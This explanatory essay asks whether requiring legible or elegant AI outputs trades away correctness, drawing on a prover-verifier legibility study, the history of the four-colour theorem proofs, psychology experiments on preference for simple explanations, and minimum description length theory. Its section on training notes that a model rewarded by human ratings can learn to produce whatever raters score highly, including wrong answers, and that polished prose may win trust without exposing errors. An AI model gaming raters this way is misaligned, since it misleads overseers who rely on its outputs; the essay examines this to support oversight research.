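# Does requiring legible or elegant AI outputs trade away correctness?

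## What do legible, elegant and correct mean, and how can they come apart?

In work on artificial intelligence, legibility is how easily a given reader can follow a system's output and spot its errors. Companies that train AI systems and reviewers who decide whether to use the results often ask for legible outputs, and many also prefer simple or elegant ones. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. They answer questions, prove theorems and write software by making such predictions one small piece at a time. People disagree about whether demanding legibility makes these answers better or worse, partly because everyday speech treats "clear", "simple", "elegant" and "right" as similar in meaning.

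### The terms

Correctness means that an answer, proof, design or program is right, regardless of how it looks. A bridge design is correct if the bridge will carry its load, however well the design is drawn.

Legibility depends on the reader. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), a study from the AI company OpenAI, calls an output legible when its reader can understand it well enough to spot any error. The paper compares legible outputs to the written opinions in which courts justify their decisions. It also distinguishes legibility from explainability. An explanation describes how a system reached its answer, right or wrong, whereas a legible solution lets the reader judge the answer without knowing how the system found it.

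Checkability is stricter. An output is checkable if a weaker verifier (a person, model or program that judges outputs) accepts it when it is correct and cannot be misled into accepting incorrect alternatives. The verifier does not have to understand the whole output.

Simplicity means having few causes, assumptions or parameters, or having a short description in a stated language. One can measure it, at least after deciding what to count. Elegance is a human judgement that a solution is economical or unified, or that it seems inevitable.

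Mathematicians' ratings of proofs suggest that elegance and simplicity are different qualities, though many mathematicians have treated them as the same. Michael Atiyah, for example, held that elegance is more or less a synonym for simplicity. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) tested that view by asking 255 mathematicians, from doctoral students to faculty, to rate how well 80 adjectives described a proof each had recently read or refereed. Ratings of "beautiful" and "elegant" had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The correlation was only 0.15 for "elegant" and "simple", and 0.08 for "beautiful" and "simple", which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. "Beautiful" was also only weakly correlated with "clear" (0.27) and "rigorous" (0.22). The ratings varied along four largely independent dimensions, which Inglis and Aberdein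 named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. The study shows how mathematicians use these words, but it cannot show whether elegant arguments are more often correct, because the proofs came from papers and books and most were presumably valid.

Elegance is also different from legibility. Inglis (2026), in *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don’t completely understand it)*, describes an experiment with George Kinnear in which second-year mathematics students read Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the real numbers between 0 and 1. The students rated the proof's aesthetic qualities, reported how well they understood it, took a comprehension test and wrote a summary for experts to mark. Students who felt they understood the proof tended to find it more appealing, but those who did better on the test or the summary did not. The experiment covered only one proof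 and one group of undergraduates, but it suggests that a reader's pleasure in an argument may not be a sign that the reader has followed it.

Experts don't share one standard either. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein report that a group of mathematicians assessing the same proof disagreed widely about its aesthetics and even its precision. So when a developer asks for "elegant" output, whether the output qualifies depends on who judges it.

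### Neat and wrong, messy and right

Mathematics supplies clean examples, because a proof is either valid or not.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Neat** | Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes | The algebraic "proof" that 1 = 2 |
| **Messy** | The 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, in its corrected form | The hand-worked part of that proof as first published, with errors in its case analysis |

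Euclid's argument takes a few lines. Suppose a finite list contains every prime number. Multiply the numbers on the list together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so a prime is missing from the list.

The false proof is about as short. Let a and b be equal and nonzero. Multiplying both sides of a = b by a gives a² = ab. Subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factorises into (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) from both sides leaves a + b = b. Since a equals b, this means 2b = b, and so 2 = 1. Every step is sound except the cancellation, which divides by zero because a − b = 0. The layout is tidy and each line seems to follow from the one before, so a reader who misses the division by zero will find the argument easy to read. By the definition above,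 though, it is legible only to a reader who notices the error.

Both entries in the bottom row come from the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. In 1879 Alfred Bray Kempe announced a proof of the theorem that is a serious counterpart to the schoolroom trick. He supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and took the smallest such map. If each region is drawn as a point, and two points are joined when their regions share a border, a result of Leonhard Euler's guarantees that some point has at most five neighbours. Four colours are enough for the rest of the map once that point is removed, because the rest is smaller than the smallest map that needs five. Kempe then put the point back and argued that one can always free a colour for it by swapping two colours along a connected chain of points.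 The whole map would then need only four colours, which contradicts the supposition.

The swapping works when the point has four neighbours or fewer. When it has five, a swap in one chain can disrupt another chain that the argument also needs. Mathematicians took 11 years to notice this flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), Percy John Heawood, who found it, at first hesitated to report it, in part because Kempe's approach was so elegant.

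Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976. They followed Kempe's plan but replaced his single points with larger pieces of map, called configurations. They had to show that any smallest map that needs more than four colors must contain at least one configuration from a fixed list, and that no configuration on the list can occur in such a map. They eventually reduced the list to 1,482 configurations. Checking the cases took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

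In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier divides the criticism of Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof into two kinds. Some of it concerned style, because such a simple statement seemed to deserve a simple proof that showed why it was true. The rest was reasonable doubt about correctness, since programmers make mistakes and readers had found several small errors in the hand-worked part, which ran to some 10,000 cases. Ulrich Schmidt, who checked about 40% of one portion of that part for a master's thesis, found a more significant error, which Appel and Haken corrected in a 1989 book. Someone leafing through the analysis would have seen little difference after the correction.

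Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, worried less about the computer than about the part of the proof meant for human readers, which, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked in full. They tried to read the proof, soon gave up, and spent a year making their own, with 633 configurations. They wrote out its long case analysis so formally that a person could check it in a few months or a computer in a few minutes. Gonthier later removed most of the remaining doubt by translating an entire proof into the language of Coq, a program that checks each logical step. This made the proof checkable without making it legible as a whole. By his account, a sceptic needs to read about 230 lines, which define maps, colourings and the real numbers, to be sure that the theorem in the file is the right one, and can skip the other 60,000 or so.

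The proof of the four color theorem has not become more elegant since. In 2026 Mikkel Thorup, Carsten Thomassen and four colleagues produced a new one with 8,202 configurations. This large set makes a faster map-coloring algorithm possible. As *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) explains, earlier proofs guarantee only one place at a time where a program can simplify a map, while the new one guarantees a number of separate places that grows in proportion to the map. A program can handle many of them together, which cuts the work for a map with n regions from roughly n² steps to roughly n log n. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, notes that everyone is satisfied the theorem is true but that no proof yet lets a reader see why. Thomassen told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer. He wants to understand why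 the theorem is true, which is a good reason to want elegance, but an elegant proof is no longer needed to establish that the theorem is correct.

### Why overseers ask for legibility

A person who cannot solve a problem may still be able to check a clear solution. Most people would need a while with pencil and paper to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a minute to confirm that 83 × 97 works. Kirchner and colleagues point out that many proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors rest on the assumption that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than producing a good one.

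The multiplication is a favourable case because the check is mechanical and hard to fool. Legal arguments, research plans and large programs have no such test, or only a partial one, so the overseer has to read them. A clear layout helps to the extent that it exposes mistakes. If it merely makes the text pleasant, the overseer may become more confident but no better informed, as Kempe's readers were. So it matters how researchers measure legibility. Kirchner and colleagues gave people limited time to judge whether a solution was correct and counted how often they were right, rather than asking whether the solution seemed clear. That looks like the safer method after the experiment with Cantor's proof, though it measures only one aspect of legibility.

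### How developers train and check language models

Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and the kinds of attempt that earn a higher reward become more likely in future, so what the model learns depends heavily on what is rewarded.

In reinforcement learning on final answers, a program compares the model's answer with a known solution and ignores the working. Kirchner and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics problems. The working can then drift into any form that helps the model reach the right number, and people may find it hard to follow. In training on human ratings, the reward comes from people's judgements of the outputs. This works for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a summary, but the model learns to produce whatever raters score highly, which can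 include wrong answers.

A language model often writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Writing these steps tends to improve accuracy. Overseers can also check them for signs of error or misconduct, but the steps may not be easy to read.

Proof checkers verify a proof's logic without a human reader. In Lean, the best known of them, a mathematician or a model writes every step of a proof as computer code, and the software checks that the steps form a valid chain of logic. An ugly proof passes as easily as a graceful one. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* points out that somebody still has to make sure the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant to prove, which can be very difficult. Developers can publish one proof for human readers and a Lean version for machines, as OpenAI did in 2026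 (Spencer, *AI solves 50 year old maths problem*).

### Where the demand acts

A preference for legible or elegant work can influence the search for hypotheses, model training, or a reviewer's decision about what to accept. Its effects differ at each stage, so evidence from one stage does not establish its effects at the others.

During search, the preference determines which ideas people try. The mathematician Hermann Weyl, quoted by Inglis and Aberdein, said that when he had to choose between the true and the beautiful, he usually chose the beautiful. Such a taste can protect correctness by steering people away from theories with so many adjustable parts that they would fit any data. The theory of minimum description length makes this idea precise. But the same taste can also rule out the only method that works. If mathematicians had searched only for proofs a person can read through, the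 four-colour theorem would still be unproved. Judging the preference at this stage requires knowing how often simpler hypotheses turn out to be true in a given field, compared with fair rivals.

Requiring legible or elegant outputs during training changes the model itself. A model that must satisfy a reader as well as reach the right answer may solve fewer problems, and researchers call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. But overseers who can follow the output may also catch errors and stop rewarding them. The natural test is to train the same model with and without the requirement and compare the two on the same problems, and the result doesn't depend on whether Weyl's instinct was right.

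A reviewer can only accept or reject a finished output, so the possible mistakes are rejecting a correct one and accepting an incorrect one. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's incorrect proof of the four-color theorem for 11 years. They were long reluctant to accept the 1976 proof, partly for the good reason that some pages had not been checked and partly as a matter of taste. According to *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* (2018), some mathematicians will not accept a theorem until someone has found an elegant proof of it, but it doesn't give a count of how many do. Famous cases can't show how common this is either, because people remember them for being unusual. A fair test would give reviewers correct and incorrect work, each in a polished and a rough version, and record which ones they accept.

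## Do people favour simple explanations more than the evidence warrants?

Distrusting a complicated explanation can be reasonable, because two things going wrong is often less likely than one. To test whether people take this distrust too far, psychologists give them a simple and a complex explanation of the same facts and control how probable each one is. People usually favour the simple explanation more than the odds justify. This preference shrinks considerably when the odds are easy to see, and it often reverses with everyday explanations.

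### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) ran four experiments in which students diagnosed aliens on a fictional planet. An alien has soreness and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, a second always causes the soreness but never the spots, and a third always causes the spots but never the soreness. The alien could therefore have the first disease alone or the other two together, and the students chose the explanation they found "most satisfying".

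In the first experiment, Lombrozo didn't tell students how common the diseases were, and 96% of those who faced this choice picked Tritchet's syndrome. This preference need not be a bias. Suppose each disease affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, and having one doesn't change the chance of having another. Then 1 alien in 15 has Tritchet's syndrome, but only 1 in 225 has both of the others. About four in ten students gave this kind of reason, saying one disease seemed more likely than two.

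In the second experiment, Lombrozo divided 144 students into eight groups and told each group how many aliens had each disease, so the students no longer had to guess. The number with Tritchet's syndrome was always 50, but the numbers for the other two diseases varied between groups. At the extreme, an alien was ten times as likely to have both of the other diseases as to have Tritchet's.

In one group's version, 268 of the 750 aliens had one of these diseases and 280 had the other. The probability of having both is 268/750 × 280/750, or about 0.133 (100 aliens). The probability of having Tritchet's is 50/750, or about 0.067. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies each figure by the chance that the explanation would produce the symptoms. That chance is 1 for both explanations, so the probability that Tritchet's is the right explanation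 is 0.067 / (0.067 + 0.133), or one third, but 67% of the group chose it.

Across all eight groups, the students behaved as if they had started out believing the one-disease explanation was about four times as likely as the other, and had then used the figures properly. Multiplying odds of 1 to 2 by four gives 2 to 1, which matches the 67%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, a later review by Lombrozo, gives a different threshold, reporting that most people chose two diseases only when that explanation was ten times as likely. The two figures are compatible because no group faced odds between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1.

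In the third experiment, Lombrozo showed 108 other students the aliens themselves, a screenful at a time, with a visible sign marking those that had each disease. These students also favoured simple explanations, though somewhat less strongly.

| Odds of one disease against two | Probability of one disease | Chose one disease after reading figures | Chose one disease after seeing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
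| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Comparing the share of students who chose one disease with the probability of that explanation is a lenient test, because a student who always picked the likelier explanation would never choose one disease in the lower three rows.

After choosing, the students in the third experiment estimated how common each disease was. The true figure for the disease that explained both symptoms was about 7%. At odds of 1 to 2, students who had chosen that disease put it at 19% on average, while those who had chosen two diseases put it at 8%. At 1 to 10, the estimates were 29% and 10%, although that gap was not statistically significant on its own. Estimates of the other two diseases showed no such difference. According to Lombrozo's review, later work found that the distortion was larger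 when people chose an explanation before recalling the frequencies than when they chose afterwards. Choosing a simple explanation therefore seems to change what people remember of the evidence against it. Some students may still have misjudged the frequency first and chosen accordingly, but the later work makes that less likely to explain the whole effect.

The students were asked for the most satisfying explanation, so they might have been expressing a taste rather than a belief about which was most likely. Lombrozo tested this in the fourth experiment with odds of 2 to 3. At those odds, 61% had earlier chosen one disease. When she asked for the most likely explanation instead, 46% still chose one disease, a drop too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. When she kept the original question but added how many aliens had each pair of diseases, the share fell to 17%. Most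 students in the second experiment could have worked this number out, since 69% solved a similar multiplication on the next page. But those who solved it were hardly less likely to choose the simple explanation, so it seems that many never thought to do the calculation.

### Which causes people count

All of this measures simplicity by the number of causes, which can be counted in more than one way. Suppose a patient is tired and losing weight. One explanation is that insomnia and a poor appetite arose separately. Another is that depression caused both. The second explanation has three causes rather than two, but it leaves only the depression unexplained, while the first leaves both the insomnia and the poor appetite unexplained.

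Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, distinguish two measures of an explanation's simplicity, its total number of causes ("node simplicity") and its number of unexplained causes ("root simplicity"). In four experiments with invented diseases, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, and the total number made no detectable difference. By this standard, a long proof from a few axioms is simpler than a short program that depends on several unexplained constants. A reviewer who objects to length alone is applying a different standard from these participants.

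Evidence for a more complex explanation weakened people's preference for fewer unexplained causes but did not remove it. Researchers disagree about whether this preference is a bias. Chu and Tenenbaum modelled Pacer and Lombrozo's key results and concluded that probability alone can account for one form of it. After all, two problems that appear together are less of a coincidence if they share a cause.

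### Overlooked absences and easy reading

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, trace part of the preference for simple explanations to a specific mistake. Their example is a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would cause only the slowness and a winding malfunction only the skipping. An "agnostic" explanation attributes both problems to the spring-plugs and leaves open whether the clock has other faults. An "atheist" explanation attributes them to the spring-plugs and adds that the gears and the winding are fine.

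The difference matters when faults are common. If each fault occurs independently in 80% of clocks, the simple explanation is more likely on the agnostic reading, because misplaced spring-plugs occur in 80% of clocks and the other two faults occur together in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. But misplaced spring-plugs occur alone in only 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% of clocks, because two common faults must both be absent. The other two faults occur without misplaced spring-plugs in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%, so the complex explanation is four times as likely. If each fault occurs in only 20% of clocks, the simple explanation is more likely on either reading.

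Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave 291 adults explanations that spelled out the absences, and asked them to compare the explanations on a scale from −5 to 5, with positive numbers favouring the simple one. People who reasoned correctly would have given a positive rating when faults were rare and an equally large negative rating when they were common. When asked which explanation was more likely given the clock's problems, participants gave an average rating of 1.84 when faults were rare and still gave 1.13 when they were common. Among the 96 people whose pattern of answers to this question could be classified, 43% consistently ignored the absences and 14% consistently took account of them.

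In a further experiment, the absence of a cause affected the outcome. In one example, someone has used exactly four ounces of oil in a factory where machine A takes four ounces and machines B and C take two each. Anyone who concludes that the oil went into machine A has to notice that B and C got none, because otherwise the total would be more than four ounces. Changes like this reduced the bias, as we would expect if people had been overlooking the absences before.

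The students' answers in the Zorg experiment look worse on the same reading. Lombrozo counted every alien with Tritchet's syndrome, whatever else it had. In the example above, only about 20 aliens would have Tritchet's alone, while about 93 would have the other two diseases without Tritchet's. The odds against the popular answer would then be nearly 5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

Another account is that people may favour simple explanations because they are easier to take in. Psychologists call this ease fluency, and an explanation with fewer causes is usually more fluent. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* separates the effect of fluency from that of the number of causes. In its experiments, people sometimes overrated the simple explanation, but the bias disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly, and also after people had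 seen several similar problems, even though the number of causes stayed the same. People's estimates of how probable each explanation was before seeing the evidence erred towards the complex one, because of mistakes in arithmetic. This conflicts with Lombrozo's account of the Zorg data, which supposes that people start out thinking the simple explanation is more likely.

If these results hold up, part of people's apparent preference for simple explanations is a preference for legible ones. A clearer description can then help people judge a complicated answer fairly without changing the answer itself. But clear writing could also make people more willing to accept a complicated answer that is wrong.

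In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a set of experiments with 1,312 participants, merely calling an explanation the "simplest" also led people to favour it more than the probabilities supported. Calling an explanation the "most complex" or "most unifying" had no such reliable effect. The "simplest" label had less influence when the subject was familiar and less mathematical.

Attending to simplicity does not necessarily make people less accurate overall. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies in which 766 participants judged which of two explanations was more likely, aiming either for accuracy or for efficiency. Those aiming for accuracy relied on simplicity more, and generally combined it with what they knew about the probabilities. Relying on simplicity was associated with slower and more accurate judgements. Participants reported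 for themselves what they had relied on, however, so careful people may have both used simplicity more and made fewer mistakes. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use simplicity mainly to save effort.

### People against an ideal observer

The disease and clock problems depend on arithmetic and careful reading. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, a study in eLife, uses a task that depends on neither. (Occam's razor is the principle of not assuming more than the facts require.) In each of 500 trials, participants saw ten dots and two shapes, such as a point and a line. A computer had chosen a spot on one of the shapes and scattered the dots around it, and participants judged which shape the dots had come from.

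When the dots lie midway between the point and the line, the point is the more likely source. The line could have produced dots around any spot along its length, so it was less likely to produce them in this particular place. The researchers calculated how strongly an ideal Bayesian observer, which makes the best possible use of the dots, would favour the simpler shape. They scored 202 people on a scale where 0 means ignoring complexity and 1 means giving it the ideal weight relative to distance.

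Whether people favour simplicity too much depends on the kind of simplicity. In the study, people penalised a line's extra freedom, compared with a point, 4.66 times as heavily as they should have. The ratio was 2.21 for the way a shape curves, 1.12 for the effect of a line's ends, and only 0.23 for a line's length. The researchers suggest that people give most weight to features that are easy to assess, such as whether a shape is a point or a line.

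Participants whose weights were further from the ideal tended to make more mistakes, especially with points and lines. But the researchers calculated that an ideal observer would get only about five more answers right in 500 than an observer who looked at distance alone.

A second experiment removed any reason to prefer simplicity. The researchers told 201 new participants to pick whichever shape was closer to the centre of the dots. People still penalised complexity, with scores of 2.29 for points against lines and 2.27 for curvature. Artificial neural networks trained on this version of the task scored close to zero on every measure, while networks trained on the original version came close to the ideal. The difference between people and networks may be partly due to practice, because the networks trained extensively on the right answers, while people had only a short tutorial and then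 a score after every 100 trials. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the study used only four pairs of shapes. The researchers replied that two of the four kinds of complexity vary with the position of the dots, so the experiment covered more cases than that number suggests, but they agreed that a wider range of shapes was worth testing.

### When people prefer the fuller account

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo list several experiments in which people preferred complex explanations to simple ones. The best known, from 2017, used explanations that people had written for each other about history, public health, law and social policy. Most came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain accounts of difficult subjects. Each of 235 Americans rated one of 24 explanations. Those that seemed more complex got higher ratings for quality, with a correlation of 0.49. Quality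 ratings also rose with the number of unexplained causes (a correlation of 0.64), which is the reverse of what the Zorg experiments would suggest.

Longer explanations may also be better in other ways, so a second experiment held the content fixed. The researchers wrote two explanations for each of six facts, such as the growth of China's population under the one-child policy, and joined the two to make a third. Ninety people rated them. The joined version scored higher than the average of its two parts for all six facts, and 75 of the 90 gave joined versions higher ratings on average.

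Both sets of results can be true, because the tasks differ. On Zorg, either explanation guarantees the symptoms, so adding another disease explains nothing more, and the student has to decide which explanation is true. A reader on Reddit assesses a single explanation and usually trusts its claims. Each added cause makes the outcome seem more inevitable, and the reader doesn't consider that each added claim could also be wrong. One explanation for China's growth cited a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. These quality ratings measure how complete an explanation feels, and a false addition can raise them.

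The studies also differ in subject matter. The diseases of Zorg always produce their symptoms, while most of the Reddit questions were about societies. *Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* (2017) reports that people prefer simplicity more strongly when causes always produce their effects than when chance plays a part, and more strongly for physical systems than for social ones. Lombrozo's review adds that, in curve fitting, people sometimes favour an overly complicated line because its complexity makes it seem to fit the data better.

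Readers in the Reddit ratings also appear to have rewarded fluent prose that sounded knowledgeable rather than prose that was easy to read, which complicates the idea that people mistake ease of reading for quality. How well written an explanation seemed was among the strongest predictors of its rating (correlation 0.79). But standard readability formulas, which score a text by the length of its words and sentences, did not predict quality, and the explanations people thought well written tended to be harder by those formulas.

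### From students to expert reviewers

Most participants in these studies were students or people recruited online, judging matters outside their expertise. The group closest to a technical panel was the 20 computer science graduate students in an earlier experiment by David Lagnado, which Lombrozo describes. He gave them a similar medical problem, and none preferred the simple explanation when it was less probable. But he had told them the probability of having both diseases, and each student saw several versions of the problem, which made its purpose fairly obvious. Their good performance could reflect their training or the way he presented the problem.

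Evidence about other superficial features suggests that expertise helps people judge explanations. Lombrozo reports that irrelevant neuroscience jargon made bad explanations of psychological findings seem less bad to non-experts, while experts were better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Adding irrelevant mathematics to a scientific abstract also raised readers' opinion of the research. She lists how expertise affects the preference for simplicity as an open question. If these results also apply to simplicity, the reviewers most likely to be misled are those who judge abstract or mathematical work outside their own field, and people checking AI output may often be in that position.

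In the experiments, the bias was weakest when people could see the relevant probabilities, so a reviewer who is uneasy about a messy program would benefit from checking how often it passes its tests before deciding. Describing a complicated answer more clearly may also help.

Asking for an explanation can also affect how people search for an answer. Lombrozo describes experiments in which people learned to sort made-up creatures into two categories. Those who had to explain why each creature belonged to its category were more likely to discover a subtle rule that covered every case. When there was no such rule and people had to memorise each creature's peculiarities, the explainers learned more slowly and made more errors, apparently because they kept looking for a rule. An expert who insists on an elegant account of an irregular problem could lose time in the same way.

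The factor of four measured in the Zorg study of alien diseases is not an estimate of how often experts reject correct work, such as a sound proof, because it is ugly. The students chose between two ready-made explanations, and the experimenter had fixed the odds of each. A referee usually has one proof or program and no odds, but can check the steps or run the code. Studies of people rating AI outputs come closer to that situation.

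## Does theory say that a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true?

The researchers in the disease and clock experiments set the odds, so they could work out when the simple explanation was more likely. Scientists comparing real hypotheses rarely know the odds, and statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to work out how much weight simplicity deserves without them. Their results support the claim that a flexible hypothesis needs more evidence, because it could also have fitted many other outcomes. This is weaker than the claim that simple hypotheses are usually true, which none of them has proved.

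### Learning as compression

The most developed of these theories is minimum description length (MDL), introduced by Jorma Rissanen in 1978, which treats learning as compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits, or bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. In the third, 0 is about four times as common as 1. A code designed for that proportion can shorten the sequence to about 7,200 bits, because the proportion is a regularity even though the order of the digits is random.

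Compressing data is an achievement because most data don't compress. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits but far fewer short descriptions, so less than one sequence in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself. This holds only if one chooses the code before seeing the data, because a code chosen afterwards can make any observed sequence look simple by abbreviating it to "1".

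Under MDL, the best hypothesis H is the one with the smallest total L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state H and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D with the help of H. Suppose we fit a curve to 20 points. A straight line takes few bits to state, but it may miss the points by a long way, and those errors take many bits to list. A polynomial of degree 19 can pass through every point, leaving no errors to list, but it has 20 coefficients to state. The curve with the smallest total is usually between these extremes.

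### Code lengths are probabilities in another form

MDL uses codes in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. For example, 0, 10 and 11 could stand for three hypotheses. A codeword of length L takes up a share 2^(−L) of all possible strings of bits, namely the strings that begin with it. Different codewords take up separate shares, so the shares can't add up to more than 1. Here they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This rule is the Kraft inequality:

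Σ 2^(−L(H)) ≤ 1

The quantity 2^(−L(H)) therefore behaves like a prior probability, the probability of a hypothesis before anyone has seen the data. The conversion also works in the other direction. Given any probability distribution P, one can construct a code that uses about −log₂ P(H) bits for each hypothesis H, and likewise −log₂ P(D|H) bits for the data. The total length is then

L(H) + L(D|H) = −log₂ [P(H) × P(D|H)]

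By Bayes' rule, the product in brackets is proportional to the probability of the hypothesis given the data. So the hypothesis with the shortest total description is also the most probable, provided that 2^(−L(H)) is the right prior.

Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, but the number of bits depends on the code. Someone who finds an intricate hypothesis plausible can give it a short codeword, and it will then count as simple. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that simplicity is relative to a way of measuring description length, just as high probability is relative to a probability distribution. The equation translates an assumption about probability into one about length and gives no independent reason to believe either.

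In an infinite list of hypotheses ordered from short to long, the probabilities must eventually shrink towards zero, whatever the prior. This is because at most two hypotheses can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most four can have 1/4 or more, and so on. But the tenth hypothesis on the list can still be more probable than the first.

### Sixty heads in a hundred tosses

To see how the two lengths trade off, suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. We can hypothesize either that the coin is fair or that it is biased, with a chance of heads that we have to estimate from the data.

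A code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss, or 100 bits in total. The best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6. A code designed for that probability uses −log₂ 0.6 = 0.737 bits for each head and −log₂ 0.4 = 1.322 bits for each tail. The data then take 60 × 0.737 + 40 × 1.322 = 97.1 bits, which is 2.9 bits fewer.

However, the description must also include the bias. Specifying the exact number of heads, from 0 to 100, takes 6.7 bits. That is more precision than the data support, because 100 tosses can hardly distinguish a bias of 0.60 from one of 0.61. An estimate from n tosses is uncertain by roughly 1/√n, so only about √n values are distinguishable. Specifying one of them takes log₂ √n bits, or ½ log₂ n, which is 3.3 bits for 100 tosses. The biased-coin description therefore totals 100.4 bits, which is less than half a bit longer than the fair-coin description.

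| Result | Fair coin | Data with fitted bias | Stating the bias | Total with fitted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 heads in 100 | 100 bits | 97.1 bits | 3.3 bits | 100.4 bits |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 971.0 bits | 5.0 bits | 975.9 bits |

With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the proportion of heads is the same, but the description using the biased coin is 24 bits shorter. The number of bits saved by encoding the tosses with the bias grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the number needed to state the bias grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses. By this formula, a coin that kept landing heads 60% of the time would count as biased after about 120 tosses. A model with k adjustable parameters needs about (k/2) log₂ n bits to state them, where n is the number of observations, so MDL selects a complex model once there are enough data for its better fit to save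 more bits than its extra parameters require.

Bayesian statistics leads to much the same conclusion without using codes. A fair coin lands heads exactly 60 times in 100 with probability 1.08%. A bias of 0.6 raises that to 8.1%, but the hypothesis that the coin has some unknown bias also includes biases such as 0.1 and 0.9, which make 60 heads very unlikely. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, then so is every number of heads from 0 to 100, and 60 heads has a probability of 1/101, or 0.99%, so the result very slightly favors the fair coin. Getting 600 heads in 1,000 strongly favors the unknown bias, which gives that result a probability of 1/1,001, compared with about 1 in 22 billion for the fair coin.

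This calculation penalises the flexible hypothesis even if both hypotheses start equally probable, so it doesn't assume that the world is simple. A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over more outcomes, which leaves less for the one that occurred. The ideal observer in the experiment with dots and shapes favoured the simpler shape for the same reason. But the size of the penalty depends on prior beliefs. It would have been smaller for someone who had expected a bias near 0.6, because they would have put more probability there.

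### Flexibility and the number of parameters

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. Grünwald gives the example of two formulas for how bright a light appears at a given intensity. Stevens' formula makes brightness a power of intensity, Fechner's makes it a logarithm, and each has two parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, added noise, and fitted both formulas to each sample. Although the data came from Fechner's formula, Stevens' fitted better in 67% of the trials because it was flexible enough to fit the noise.

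Rissanen's later version of the theory, refined MDL, measures this flexibility directly. It takes every data set that could have occurred, finds the probability that the model's best-fitting member gives it, and adds up these probabilities. The logarithm of the sum is the model's complexity. For 100 tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the sum is about 13, as if the possible biases amounted to 13 distinguishable coins. Choosing among 13 coins takes 3.7 bits, slightly more than the rough formula gave, and the fair coin still wins.

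Refined MDL also partly answers the complaint that simplicity is arbitrary. When comparing a few well-behaved models, the measure stays the same however the formulas are written. Grünwald concedes that some choice remains when the list of models is infinite. For example, a model of a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit may depend on the one before requires two parameters. It has at least two simpler versions with a single parameter. One makes the digits independent, and another makes the chance of repeating a digit the same after a 0 as after a 1. MDL requires the statistician to divide the large family into simpler parts, but gives no precise guidance on which of these versions to treat as the simple one.

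### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to avoid such choices by including every pattern a computer can generate. His theory is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence and then stops. The first million digits of π look random, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low, because a short program can calculate them.

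*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the prior in its usual form:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here x is a sequence of bits, ℓ(p) is the length of a program p, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. If a computer runs a program written by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular 10-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−10), and M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The predicted probability of a given next bit is M for the sequence with that bit added, divided by M for the sequence so far. Short programs contribute most to the sum, so simple continuations tend to get higher probability.

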